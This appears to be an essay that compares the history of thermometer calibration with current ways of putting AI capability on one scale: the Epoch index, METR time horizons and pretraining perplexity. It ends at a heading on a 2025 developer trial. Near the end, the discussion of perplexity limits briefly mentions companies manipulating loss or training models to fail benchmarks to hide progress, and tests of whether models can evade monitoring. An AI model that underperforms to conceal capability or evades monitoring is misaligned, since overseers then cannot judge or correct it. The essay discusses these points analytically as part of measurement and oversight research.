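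The thermometer also needed correcting. It broke on the way back to London, but a twin that had agreed with it survived and read 215.3 in boiling water instead of 212. The scale therefore had 183.3 degrees between water's freezing and boiling points instead of 180. The reading of −40 for freezing mercury was 72 degrees below water's freezing point, and 72 × 180 / 183.3 is about 70.7, which puts mercury's freezing point at −38.7°F. The modern value is −37.9°F. By 1795, *Observations on the best methods of producing artificial cold* treated mercury's freezing point, given as −39°F, as no less settled than water's.

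Hutchins's result assumed that mercury contracts evenly down to its freezing point, which no mercury thermometer could test. In 1837 the French physicist Claude Pouillet first checked that a thermocouple of bismuth and copper matched an air thermometer in a paste of dry ice, which is much colder than freezing mercury. The thermocouple then gave −40.5°C for mercury's freezing point, and six alcohol thermometers came within half a degree of that.

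The seven readings agree closely, but all are about 1 to 2 degrees below the modern value of −38.8°C. Cavendish's corrected figure of −39.3°C was closer. The alcohol thermometers were probably not independent of the others either. Judging by the table of three liquids, an alcohol thermometer marked only at 0 and 100 would read about −35 at this temperature, so Pouillet's probably had a calibration point below 0 as well. If he took that point from the air thermometer, any error in the air thermometer's reading would have carried over to all six alcohol thermometers.

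### Wedgwood's clay and silver

Mercury boils at about 675°F, far below the temperature of a pottery kiln. The potter Josiah Wedgwood therefore measured the heat of his kilns by how much clay shrank in them, which he found more accurate than judging it by colour. The Royal Society's *Degrees Wedgwood* (2023) describes his gauge, which had a tapering gap between brass bars. An unheated piece of clay fitted the widest part of the gap, which marked zero. After firing, the piece had shrunk and fitted further along.

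For comparing one kiln with another, this scale needed no connection with any other. But Wedgwood wanted to know what his degrees meant in Fahrenheit, and the clay began to shrink only at a red heat, where mercury thermometers had stopped working. He bridged the gap with a piece of silver, whose expansion he could compare with mercury at low temperatures and with clay at high ones. If one degree of silver expansion equals a Fahrenheit degrees, and one Wedgwood degree equals b degrees of silver expansion, then one Wedgwood degree equals a × b Fahrenheit degrees. Wedgwood arrived at 130. His zero corresponded to 1077°F, so a reading of W meant

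F = 1077 + 130W

The silver measurements overlapped with both scales, but the conversion also assumes that silver expands and clay shrinks, each at its own steady rate. Linking an easy AI test to a hard one through models that can take both involves a similar assumption.

Silver melted at 28 Wedgwood degrees, which the formula converts to 4717°F. The modern value is about 1763°F. The table gives some melting points Chang collected, in degrees Fahrenheit except for the Wedgwood readings.

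| Metal | Wedgwood reading | Wedgwood's conversion | Other methods, lowest to highest | Modern value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lead | none | none | 500 to 631 | 621 |
| Silver | 28 | 4717 | 1000 to 2233 | 1763 |
| Gold | 32 | 5237 | 1301 to 2590 | 1948 |
| Copper | 27 | 4587 | 1450 to 2548 | 1984 |
| Cast iron | 130 | 17,977 | 1601 to 3479 | 2100 to 2190 |

A smaller conversion factor alone would not have corrected the scale. Copper melts at a higher temperature than silver or gold, but its melting point on the clay scale was lower than either of theirs. The clay also shrank at very different rates as the temperature rose. If Wedgwood's zero was right, each of his degrees was worth about 27°F between red heat and the melting point of gold, but only about 2°F between the melting points of gold and cast iron.

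These comparisons were impossible at the time because the modern values did not exist. Conformity did little to prevent errors. By Wedgwood's conversion, an air furnace reached 21,877°F, about twice the temperature of the Sun's surface, but nobody then had a better figure for either temperature. Chang argues that each of the rival methods was as poorly founded as the clay, and that their main advantage was that they agreed with one another.

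One rival method was to drop a hot piece of metal into ice and weigh the water that melted. If a mass m of metal with specific heat c melts a mass M of ice, and melting a unit of ice takes heat L, then the metal's temperature above freezing was

t = ML / mc

This assumes that c is the same for hot metal as for cold. Measuring temperature by the expansion of platinum required a similar assumption about its rate of expansion, and measuring it by how long an object took to cool required a law of cooling that nobody had tested at such temperatures. Air thermometers needed bulbs that could survive the heat, such as James Prinsep's gold bulb and Pouillet's platinum one. Regnault had not yet tested air thermometers against one another.

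The rivals agreed only roughly, with results for silver ranging from 1682 to 2233 even when a figure of 1000 is excluded. Their agreement was also partly misleading, because hot metals expand more and absorb more heat per degree than cold ones. Anyone who assumes constant rates will therefore overestimate high temperatures with both platinum and ice. Five of the seven results for gold are indeed above the modern value.

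Some of the figures may not be independent, either. Chang's table includes a second conversion of the clay scale, at about 62.5 Fahrenheit degrees per clay degree, which gives 1893 for silver and 2518 for gold. The same two numbers appear among the results from other methods, so somebody probably adjusted the clay scale to fit them.

The agreement among the rival methods still justified rejecting Wedgwood's conversion, which put the melting point of silver at 4717°F. For that figure to be right, every rival result would have had to be too low by a factor of more than two, even though the methods relied on different assumptions. But the agreement didn't justify much confidence in any particular figure near 2000°F.

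### From touch to numbers

Chang calls the general process *epistemic iteration*. People adopt a standard they know may be imperfect, use it to investigate, and then correct it using what they find. In thermometry, the process began with touch. People trusted the first thermoscopes because the liquid moved when things felt warmer or colder. Later they trusted thermoscopes over touch. Isaac gives the example of caves, which feel warmer in winter than in summer although a thermoscope shows the opposite.

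This may seem inconsistent, since touch was the original reason for trusting the thermoscope. In The HPS Podcast's *Hasok Chang on 'Epistemic Iteration'*, Chang answers that the thermoscope was more consistent because it gives one reading for lukewarm water that two hands may judge differently. People kept most of their judgements by touch and gave up the ones that conflicted with each other.

Galileo's thermoscope, from the 1590s, was open to the air, so its liquid moved with changes in atmospheric pressure as well as temperature. Machin (2024), in *Evolution of temperature measurement*, credits Ferdinando II, Grand Duke of Tuscany, with solving this problem in 1654 by sealing alcohol in a glass tube. A numbered scale required fixed points, and early choices were poor. Santorio Santorio, a professor of medicine at Padua, used snow and a candle flame, and a thermometer made in Florence used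 snow and the hottest day of the year.

Chang distinguishes two kinds of progress. Putting numbers on a thermoscope is *enrichment*, because it adds information and keeps the old ordering. Overruling touch is *self-correction*, because it changes some of the original judgements. He compares self-correction to using a pair of scratched glasses that are still good enough for their wearer to see the scratches.

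A smaller example shows how repeated correction can remove an error. When Daniel Fahrenheit mixed liquids at different temperatures, the vessel's temperature affected the result. He could have avoided this by starting with the vessel at the temperature of the mixture, but that was what he was trying to find. Chang suggests starting with the vessel at a temperature halfway between those of the two liquids, measuring the mixture, and repeating the experiment with the vessel at the temperature just measured.

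For example, one part of water at 100 degrees and three parts at 0 should settle at 25, if water's specific heat is constant. Suppose that the vessel takes as much heat per degree as 0.4 parts of water. If it starts at 50, the mixture settles at

(100 + 0.4 × 50) / 4.4 = 27.3

Starting the vessel at 27.3 gives 25.2, and starting it at 25.2 gives 25.02. Each round removes ten elevenths of the remaining error, and the experimenter doesn't need to know the right answer in advance. But the procedure corrects only the error introduced by the vessel. If the thermometer reads 27 when the true temperature is 25, the results will converge on 27.

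Iteration can also fail. Newton's method for solving equations improves a guess step by step, but a bad first guess may lead it further from the answer. Chang's scientific example is alchemy, which led to useful discoveries but failed in its original aims.

### What thermodynamics added

Gas thermometers that agree with one another may still share an error. Thomson's 1854 definition of temperature, based on the heat an ideal engine takes in and gives out, provided a standard independent of them. But nobody could build an ideal engine, so Thomson still had to connect his definition to a real instrument.

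He and Joule forced gas through a porous plug from a high pressure to a lower one and measured how much it cooled. A gas whose volume at constant pressure is exactly proportional to absolute temperature would not cool at all. Let V be the volume of the gas at constant pressure, and q the heat needed to bring the gas back to its original temperature for each unit by which the pressure drops. Thermodynamics then implies that

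dT / T = dV / (V + q)

If q is zero, T is proportional to V. Air near room temperature cools by roughly a quarter of a degree per atmosphere, which makes q about 0.3 per cent of V, so an air thermometer marked at 0 and 100 should be wrong by only one or two hundredths of a degree between those points. This calculation gives the error of a single gas, including any part it shares with other gases, whereas comparing thermometers could reveal only the differences between gases.

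In principle, the correction need not be circular, even though Joule and Thomson measured the cooling with ordinary thermometers. To find q, which is an amount of heat, an experimenter only has to know when the gas is back at its starting temperature, and a thermoscope can show that. In practice, experimenters can measure the cooling with the air scale, use the result to correct the scale, and repeat the process with the corrected scale. The results converge quickly because the correction is so small. If the thermometer's degrees are wrong by 1 per cent, a correction of 0.02 degrees changes by only about 0.0002 degrees. NYU's notes credit Hugh Callendar and Henry Le Chatelier with putting the absolute scale into practice through this kind of repeated correction.

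Scientists eventually corrected the original fixed points too. Since 2019, the definition of the kelvin has relied on a fixed value for the Boltzmann constant, which relates temperature to the energy of molecules, and no longer on water. Instrument makers once set the boiling point of water at 100 by definition, but it is now measured, and is about 99.97°C at standard atmospheric pressure on the current practical scale.

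### Whether the reasoning is circular

A sceptic can object that people trust thermometers because of the laws of heat, which they trust because of experiments with thermometers. Jalloh, following Tal, finds the same circularity in ordinary calibration. Experimenters assume that two instruments measure the same quantity, use that assumption to find and correct errors, and then treat agreement between the corrected readings as support for the assumption.

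Nobody has found beliefs that need no support and would fix a temperature scale, so we can't avoid a circle by starting from them. The alternative is *coherentism*, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* defines as the view that beliefs are justified by how well they fit together. Chang uses coherence mainly to explain how knowledge improves. He borrows the philosopher Otto Neurath's comparison of people seeking knowledge to sailors rebuilding their ship at sea, with no dry dock where they could take it apart. Chang says that when successive corrections converge, the result is stable enough to build on, but he doesn't treat convergence as proof that the result is true.

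Jalloh replies that improvement over time doesn't remove the circularity, because at any moment the methods still depend on one another. Doubt about one assumption spreads to the whole set. The danger is greatest in a new range, where the old method can no longer be used to detect an error.

His remedy is a check that doesn't depend on how the instruments work. Quantities have *dimensions*, such as mass (M), length (L) and time (T), and two methods can measure the same quantity only if their results have the same dimensions. Pressure is force divided by area, so its dimensions are M/(LT²). A mercury pressure gauge gives the pressure as the height of the column times the density of mercury times the acceleration due to gravity:

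L × M/L³ × L/T² = M/(LT²)

The dimensions match, so the gauge passes the dimensional check. The check is a real constraint but a loose one, because energy per unit of volume also has the dimensions M/(LT²), and the check can't reveal that a spring has become unreliable at high pressure. Jalloh acknowledges that passing it isn't sufficient and that sciences without a system of dimensions, such as psychology, need some other check.

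Isaac argues that numbers limit what coherence can achieve. Astronomers can make their classifications consistent by redefining "planet", but no redefinition will make repeated readings of 40 and 45 equal. This is a convincing reply to the idea that agreement is only convention. It is less effective against the problem of shared bias, because an experimenter can adjust one precise instrument to match another that is precise but wrong.

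New methods offer better protection if they rely on different assumptions. For example, Machin describes a thermometer at Britain's National Physical Laboratory that infers temperature from the speed of sound in argon. It can take a week to measure one temperature, but it can expose errors in faster instruments.

Extending measurement methods to a new range is risky, but it also tests them, because it can expose errors too small to notice in the original range. An error that grows with the cube of the pressure becomes a thousand times larger when the pressure rises tenfold. Two gauges with slightly different errors of this kind may agree at 100 units of pressure and visibly disagree at 1,000. Methods that still agree in the new range have therefore passed a harder test than they did in the original one, unless someone recalibrated them against each other along the way.

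Predictions about something other than the readings can also test a scale, because they can fail. In 1849 Thomson's brother James calculated from the theory of heat engines that pressure should lower the freezing point of water by about 0.0075°C per atmosphere, and Thomson confirmed this by experiment the next year. Making thermometers agree could not have guaranteed this result, because the calculation concerned ice, not the expansion of a thermometer's liquid. But a failed prediction helps only if people are willing to blame the scale. Braun, for example, knew that mercury shrinks when it freezes but still interpreted the shrinkage as a drop in temperature.

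## Putting AI capability on one scale

Like mercury thermometers, AI benchmarks work only within a limited range. The best models of 2026 score close to 100 per cent on many tests that were hard in 2022, and nearly every 2022 model would have scored about zero on a test that is hard for the best 2026 models. To compare models released years apart, researchers have to link several tests or use a measure that doesn't reach a ceiling. The three main methods are combining benchmark scores into an index, measuring how long a task a model can complete, and measuring how well it predicts text.

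### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The research institute Epoch AI publishes an index that gives each model one capability score. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*, describe the method, which joins about 40 benchmarks and 200 models. It resembles item response theory, with a whole benchmark in place of a single question:

score(m, b) = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x)

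C_m is the capability of model m, D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b, and α_b is the benchmark's slope, which sets how quickly scores rise as models improve. If α_b is 1, a model 1 unit below the benchmark's difficulty scores 27 per cent, a model level with it scores 50 per cent, and a model 2 units above it scores 88 per cent. If α_b is 2, the same models score 12, 50 and 98 per cent. A computer searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce all the known scores. Two models can be placed on the same scale even if they took different benchmarks, as long as other models' scores link those benchmarks.

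Adding 10 to every capability and difficulty would leave the predicted scores unchanged, and so would doubling them all and halving every slope. Epoch AI therefore fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet's capability to 130 and GPT-5's to 150. In the data behind its *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, which end in December 2025, GPT-4 has a capability of 126 and Gemini 3 Pro has the highest, at 154.

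Even with two points fixed, the distances between the other models depend on the S-shaped curve σ, and other curves can fit the scores about as well. The overall trend would look much the same with another curve, but that is weak support for the distances. Index scores correlate at about 0.97 with the models' ranks, so even a plot of the ranks alone, which contain no distances, shows a similar trend.

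### METR's time horizon

METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, measures capability in units of human time. It records how long skilled people take to complete a set of tasks, mostly in software, that range from a few seconds to many hours. It then gives the same tasks to a model and fits the equation

P(success) = σ(α × (log h − log t))

Here t is the time people needed, and h is the model's *time horizon*. When t equals h, the chance of success is 50 per cent. Suppose a model's horizon is two hours, the logarithms are to base 2 and α is 0.6. The model then succeeds on about 65 per cent of one-hour tasks and 35 per cent of four-hour tasks. For an 80 per cent chance, the task has to be about a fifth of the horizon, or 24 minutes. A two-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that the model can reliably do two hours of a person's work, and it doesn't measure how long the model runs.

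GPT-4 had a horizon of about 5 minutes. METR estimates 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for Opus 4.6. These estimates are imprecise. Epoch AI's table gives Opus 4.5 a range from 109 to 1,225 minutes, because few of the tasks were long enough to show where the model starts to fail. For Claude Mythos Preview, a later model, METR could say only that the horizon was at least 16 hours, near the limit of what its tasks could measure, according to an Anthropic text that 53AI reposted.

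The horizon also depends on whom METR timed. METR's own engineers were about ten times faster than the people it recruited at some tasks taken from its code. If everyone had been ten times faster at everything, each horizon would be a tenth as long, though the ratios between models would be the same. The more serious problem is that long tasks differ from short ones in more than length. *Anthropic is going all in on ability without intelligence* points out that METR's short tasks tend to need little special knowledge, while the long ones need much more knowledge and problem-solving. A model might therefore fail a four-hour task because the subject is too hard, even if it could work through four hours of something easier.

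### Log-perplexity

Developers first train a language model to predict text, a stage called *pretraining*. The model reads the text as a series of *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability to every token that might come next. Let p be the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Over N tokens, its log-perplexity is

L = −(1/N) × Σ log p

For example, if a model gave the next three tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8, its log-perplexity with natural logarithms is (0.69 + 1.39 + 0.22) / 3, or about 0.77. Raising e to that power gives a *perplexity* of 2.15, so the model was about as uncertain as if it were choosing between 2.15 equally likely tokens. Lower numbers are better. Developers also call log-perplexity *pretraining loss* and calculate it on text they kept out of the training data.

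In November 2026 OpenAI published log-perplexity figures for its models on text from its own code. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, while recent models score below 0.8. A model at about 0.76 was the first to produce groundbreaking results on open problems in mathematics. Small differences per token compound over a passage. With natural logarithms, a drop from 0.91 to 0.76 makes a typical 100-token passage about 3.3 million (e¹⁵) times more probable.

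Log-perplexities from different developers are hard to compare, partly because they measure average error per token and developers may divide text into tokens differently. If two models predict a page with the same total error of 230, but one divides it into 230 tokens and the other into 250, their log-perplexities are 1.00 and 0.92. Microsoft was able to report a comparable figure of 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base model because OpenAI gave it access to the test text and both companies divide text into tokens in the same way.

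Nobody knows the lowest value a model could reach, either. Some tokens can't be predicted with certainty, so the minimum is above zero. If the minimum is 0.6, going from 0.91 to 0.76 removed nearly half of the avoidable error. If it is 0.3, the same change removed about a quarter.

### The same ranking with different distances

Epoch AI's data include both the index and the time horizon for 26 models. The two rankings have a correlation of 0.94. Part of this comes from the models' age, since newer models usually do better on everything, but the correlation is still 0.80 among the 16 models released in 2025.

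The distances are very different. From GPT-4 to GPT-5, the index rose by 24 points and the horizon doubled 4.7 times, which is one doubling for every 5.2 points. A simple formula can therefore convert one scale to the other:

h = 137 × 2^((index − 150) / 5.2)

The table compares this formula with METR's estimates for eight models.

| Model | Index | Average score on METR's tasks | Horizon (minutes) | Horizon from the formula |
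|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 125.8 | 0.36 | 5.4 | 5.5 |
| GPT-4o | 129.8 | 0.41 | 9.2 | 9.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 130.0 | 0.48 | 19 | 9.5 |
| o1 | 142.3 | 0.56 | 39 | 49 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 146.2 | 0.55 | 39 | 82 |
| o3 | 146.8 | 0.65 | 91 | 89 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 149.9 | 0.75 | 289 | 136 |
| GPT-5 | 150.0 | 0.70 | 137 | 137 |

The formula works well for most of OpenAI's models, two of which were used to set its constants. So steady growth in the index and exponential growth in the horizon are nearly the same trend on two scales. The horizon is similarly related to METR's own average scores. From GPT-4 to Opus 4.5, the horizon doubled about once for every 7-point rise in the average score.

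The exceptions may reflect real differences between the models. All nine Claude models in the data have longer horizons than the formula predicts, and Gemini 2.5 Pro has a much shorter one. METR's tasks are mostly about software, while the index covers many subjects, so one explanation is that Claude models are better at software than at other things. Noise could explain some of the gaps, but it is unlikely to explain why all nine Claude models differ from the formula in the same direction.

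Whether a new model is a large advance can depend on the scale. Opus 4.5 has a horizon of 293 minutes and Opus 4.6 has a horizon of 719 minutes. In minutes, the gain of 426 is larger than all earlier progress combined. In doublings, the gain is log₂(719 / 293), or 1.3. GPT-2, from 2019, had a horizon of about 0.04 minutes, so the progress from GPT-2 to Opus 4.5 is log₂(293 / 0.04), or 12.8 doublings, about ten times as much.

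Studies of how long people take over tasks give a reason to prefer doublings to minutes. They find that the times spread out roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale, and that more able people are faster by a roughly constant factor. If each step in difficulty multiplies the time people need, a model that improves by equal steps in difficulty will have an exponentially growing horizon. The exponential curve would then come from how human working time increases with difficulty. But a company that pays for work by the hour may reasonably care about minutes. The data can't settle which scale to use, just as the readings of three thermometers couldn't show whether mercury or alcohol expands evenly.

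### The acceleration of 2024

Some conclusions about progress don't depend on whether the scale is in minutes or doublings. If two different measures start rising faster at the same time, that might seem to show that AI progress really sped up. Epoch AI found that the best index score rose by 8.3 points a year before April 2024 and by 15.5 a year afterwards, and that METR's time horizon began growing 40 per cent faster in October 2024.

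The index result comes from 17 record-setting models. A line with one bend was 13.5 times better supported than a straight line, even after a penalty for its extra parameters. The size and date of the bend are much less certain. The 90 per cent interval for the ratio of the line's two slopes is 1.3 to 3.1, and the interval for the date is March 2023 to August 2024. Epoch AI did not compare the bent line with a smooth exponential curve.

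The two measures may also share an error, because both combine easier tests with harder ones that separate models more sharply. About the easiest quarter of METR's tasks are its shortest, which take a single step, such as choosing the right command. Most of the rest require many steps in a row. If a model's chance of getting one step right improves from 95 to 97 to 99 per cent, its score on single steps rises by only 4 points, but its chance of completing twenty steps in a row rises from 36 to 54 to 82 per cent. Steady progress would therefore raise scores slowly while models were mastering the short tasks, and quickly once they reached the long ones.

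METR fits one slope to each model's results on short and long tasks together. Changing all of Opus 4.6's failures on short tasks to passes lowers its estimated horizon by about a quarter, because the extra successes make the fitted curve steeper and it drops to 50 per cent at a shorter task length. Better results should not shorten a model's horizon, so the single slope must be a poor fit.

The index has a similar join in 2024, when researchers released many new benchmarks, mostly for mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning. Their slopes are on average about 1.5 times those of older benchmarks. The index allows for different slopes, but it assumes that every benchmark has the same shape of curve and tests the same general capability. If the new benchmarks favour reasoning, what the index measures may have changed just as developers released *reasoning models*, which work through a problem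 in writing before they answer.

Suppose models' knowledge improves by 6 points a year throughout, while their reasoning improves by 6 points a year before 2024 and 18 afterwards. After 2024, an index that gives reasoning a weight of 0.2 rises by 8.4 points a year, and one that gives it a weight of 0.8 rises by 15.6, even though the models are the same. Reasoning did speed up, but it would be a mistake to treat 15.6 as the speed of AI progress in general.

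Epoch also looked for the acceleration in three other sets of results. It appeared in METR's horizons and in a group of mathematics benchmarks, but not in WeirdML, a single machine-learning benchmark. These checks can't rule out a shared error, because the mathematics group also joins an easier test from before 2024 to harder ones that separate models more sharply. WeirdML has no such join and showed no acceleration, but one benchmark is too little evidence to show that the join caused the apparent acceleration elsewhere.

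The timing is a problem for the shared-error explanation. GPT-4's average score on METR's tasks was already 0.36 in March 2023, so it had passed the easiest quarter more than a year and a half before the bend in October 2024. The effect could have been gradual, because models start to pass some long tasks before they master all the short ones, but it should have begun earlier.

The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist observes in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that the index began rising faster in 2024 for OpenAI's models, but not until late 2025 for Anthropic's. Epoch AI's table fits the claim about 2024. OpenAI's best score rose by about 4.5 points a year from GPT-3.5 to the first version of GPT-4o, and by 15 a year from then until GPT-5.2. Anthropic's rose by about 11 a year from Claude 2 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and then by 14 a year until Opus 4.5. If steeper tests had caused the bend, they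 should have affected both companies at about the same level of capability, so the comparison is good evidence against that version of the shared error. It is not good evidence against the other version, in which the new tests favoured reasoning models, because OpenAI released such models first and its scores would therefore have risen first.

The choice of models affects the newest trends too. METR has published a graph of Anthropic's internal version of the index with a recent trend of 29 points a year. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew the graph with different groups of models and trend lines. One version that fits quite well has a jump when the larger Mythos models arrive, followed by growth 1.63 times as fast as before. The steeper slope suggests that progress will stay faster over the next year, which a one-time jump does not.

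The best way to find out whether progress sped up broadly in 2024 would be to give the same tests to old and new models. Researchers could run the models of 2022 and 2023 on the newer benchmarks and later models on the older ones, then calculate a separate index from each set of benchmarks. If progress sped up broadly, both indexes should start rising faster in 2024, at least where scores are not close to zero or 100 per cent. If only the index from the newer tests does, the acceleration was mostly in reasoning. For METR's tasks, researchers could fit separate slopes to the short and long tasks and add tasks that fill the gap between them, such as long tasks that require little special knowledge. The acceleration should still appear if it wasn't caused by joining the two groups of tasks.

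### What perplexity misses

Perplexity is a possible independent check on the other measures because it doesn't involve joining tests, but it didn't show the same rapid change. Between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, nearly three years later, the log-perplexity of OpenAI's models hardly fell, while the index rose from 126 to 152 and the horizon of OpenAI's best model went from 5 minutes to more than two hours.

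This is because developers calculate perplexity before the second main stage of training, called *reinforcement learning*, in which a model practises solving problems and a program rewards its successes. The model may then learn to plan, check its work and reason in writing before it answers, none of which changes how well the original model predicts text. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) gives these figures, with scores from Anthropic's own version of the index.

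| Model | Log-perplexity | Index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

The first three models are close to an experiment that changes one feature. Reinforcement learning raised the index by 22 points but didn't change perplexity, which is good evidence that the two measure different properties. GPT-4.5 predicts text better than o3 but scores 12 points lower, so the two measures rank these models differently. Three versions of Claude Sonnet had nearly identical losses but scores of 130, 133 and 140.

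In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted a bent line to OpenAI's log-perplexity figures. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. A company whose model had a log-perplexity of 0.76 would reach 0.70 in about five months at the new rate, compared with nearly three years at the old one.

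One possible cause is that AI has started to speed up research on AI. But *gw's Shortform* (2026) suggests that OpenAI had trouble scaling up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of research to its models all at once. OpenAI similarly attributes most of the fall to long-term research and investment in computing, and a smaller part to automation. If this is right, the line should become less steep once the company has caught up. There are too few models after the bend to tell so far.

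### A common limit based on perplexity

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the figures as part of a proposal for AI companies to agree on common limits, set by perplexity and other measurements. Companies would not cross each limit until people had become better at understanding and monitoring AI models. He expects new transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70, though he doesn't know what they will be.

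Pachocki's main argument for perplexity is that it has outlasted individual benchmarks. Tests that suited GPT-2 were too easy for GPT-4, but the same kind of prediction error has tracked pretraining progress throughout. He also lists the main objections: companies use different data, perplexity doesn't correspond to any task people care about, it misses gains from written reasoning, and its minimum is unknown. He says that as models approach the minimum, smaller reductions will correspond to larger gains in intelligence. A limit can therefore mark a place on the scale, but evenly spaced limits would not represent equal gains in capability.

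In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published his company's loss curve and a reply. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool because it can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. He sees three drawbacks to basing a limit on it: it misses the gains from reinforcement learning, companies could easily manipulate it, and limiting it would encourage them to do more reinforcement learning, which has its own safety problems. On the figures above, a loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3.

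Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* gives a simple example of how perplexity can be misleading. A model that never writes the letter Z has infinite perplexity, because it gives some tokens a probability of zero, but it could still be extremely capable. A company manipulating the measure would have to be subtler, but it would only need to make its model slightly worse at predicting the test text.

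Ivanov also estimated how much progress perplexity misses. He took 19 reasoning models that anyone can download and fitted the equation

index = a + b × log-perplexity + c × release date

Among models with equal perplexity, the index rose by c = 6.9 points a year (95 per cent interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best downloadable models improved by 13.3 points a year overall, so about half of their progress would continue even if perplexity stopped falling. The result was nearly the same for perplexity on code, web pages and other text. This partly answers critics who thought OpenAI's curve fell only because newer models train on more code.

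The estimate is useful but rough. Perplexity and release date change together, so it is difficult to separate their effects with only 19 models over 18 months. Companies would also behave differently under a limit. If they moved researchers and computers from pretraining to reinforcement learning, progress at a fixed perplexity might exceed 6.9 points a year. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, a 2026 study of thousands of public models, found that two teams with equal computing budgets can end up with models of very different capability because of the training they do after pretraining.

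Kaplan's first objection rules out a limit on perplexity alone, but Pachocki proposed using other measurements as well. Faisal reports that Kaplan would track a capability score after all training (such as the Epoch index), tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Lorica (2026) similarly argues in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that monitoring and the share of development work done by AI deserve at least as much attention as the usual measures of performance. A limit on the index also has weaknesses, since a company could train a model to fail the benchmarks or not run them. Using both perplexity and the index would help, because a company would have to hide progress in two different ways.

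### Capabilities as dispositions

Perplexity and the index disagree partly because perplexity describes the model after pretraining and the index describes the finished model. In *Measuring What AI Systems Might Do*, Voudouris, Thalmann and colleagues (2026) insist that evaluators should first say which system they are measuring. They compare a model behind safety filters to a fragile glass in a padded box. The glass is still fragile, although the glass and box together may survive a fall.

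Fragility is an example of a *disposition*, a property that consists in what would happen under certain conditions. A glass on a shelf is fragile because it would break if something hit it hard enough. Voudouris and colleagues argue that capabilities are dispositions too, and that measuring one means finding the function

p(v | π, θ)

which is the probability of some behaviour v, such as a correct answer, given the conditions π and the properties θ of the system. For a capability, π describes how demanding the task is. They distinguish capabilities from *propensities*, such as a tendency to deceive, for which π describes the incentives.

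An average score hides this function. Suppose a test has equal numbers of addition problems with 1 to 10 digits. One model solves every problem of up to 5 digits and none of the longer ones, and another solves half the problems of each length. Both score 50 per cent. On a test with 1 to 20 digits, the first model would score 25 per cent and the second, if its pattern continued, would still score 50. The first model is the better choice for a shop's bills because it makes no errors on short numbers, but a shopkeeper could not learn this from the average score on either test.

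Voudouris and colleagues make the same point with the example of measuring the temperature of a cup of tea. Somebody dips eight objects into the tea, including tubes of unknown liquid, a piece of chocolate and two people's hands, and counts how many react. If five do, the tea's temperature is recorded as "62.5%". Hotter tea would get a higher score, so the number has some meaning, but replacing the chocolate with butter would also change it.

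They recommend four steps: define the system, propose which conditions affect its behaviour, measure those conditions without using the system's own results, and vary them while recording how the probability of the behaviour changes. The index doesn't meet the third step. Its measure of a benchmark's difficulty comes from models' failures on that benchmark, so it can't be used to predict a new benchmark's difficulty from its contents. A model's score can also change when Epoch AI adds other models to the data, even though the model's capability hasn't changed. This second problem seems small in practice, since no model moved more than five places in the ranking when Epoch refitted the index with older models included.

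METR's time horizon comes closer to what Voudouris and colleagues want. METR times people on each task before any model attempts it, then finds how the models' success changes with task length. But length combines several conditions, including the number of steps and the knowledge required. METR could separate these by making sets of tasks that differ in only one, as Regnault did when he changed only the glass.

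Mapping conditions could also help estimate abilities that nobody can safely test. Voudouris and colleagues suggest varying the difficulty of harmless tasks that resemble a dangerous one and extrapolating from the results, as engineers estimate a material's strength without breaking it. But a pattern that holds for harmless tasks may not hold for dangerous ones, just as a mercury thermometer that works in milder weather can fail in a Siberian winter. Voudouris and colleagues admit that nobody has a mature theory of which conditions matter for AI models, so the method depends on guesses that researchers will have to correct as they go.

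### Whether to keep a single scale

The strongest reason to give up on a single scale of AI capability is that people want to use it for more than ranking models. We need equal steps to tell whether progress is speeding up, and a true zero to tell whether one model is twice as capable as another. METR's horizon has a true zero and equal steps in minutes, and log-perplexity has equal steps in prediction error, but nobody has shown that either corresponds to equal steps in capability. The index has equal steps only if one accepts its curve. Combining the measures wouldn't fix this, because somebody would have to choose the weights.

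Temperature was once in a similar position, which is a reason for hope, but early thermometers had two advantages. Liquids mostly expand at fairly even rates, so the thermometers' scales differed by a few degrees or a few tens of degrees, while the AI measures differ in the overall shape of their curves. Thermometers also had fixed points that anyone could reproduce with ice and boiling water. The Epoch index uses two commercial models as its fixed points, and people can repeat those measurements only while the companies keep the models available.

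A single score is still useful for some purposes. Benchmark scores tend to rise together, so a buyer can use the index to judge which of two models is probably better at a task neither has been tested on. Companies that want to agree on a limit also need numbers they can all report. For most other decisions, it is better to name the relevant ability and measure it in its own units. Someone worried about cyberattacks, for example, could record how many previously unknown faults a model finds in a given amount of code, and how that number changes as the code becomes more complex.

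## Comparing AI test scores with field trials and reports

In early 2025, AI models were passing more coding tests every few months, and many programmers said AI made them much faster. METR, which developed the time-horizon measure, timed experienced programmers at work and found that AI tools slowed them down. Tests, trials and self-reports about AI still often disagree, and each disagreement has exposed an unchecked assumption.

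### The 2025 trial of experienced developers

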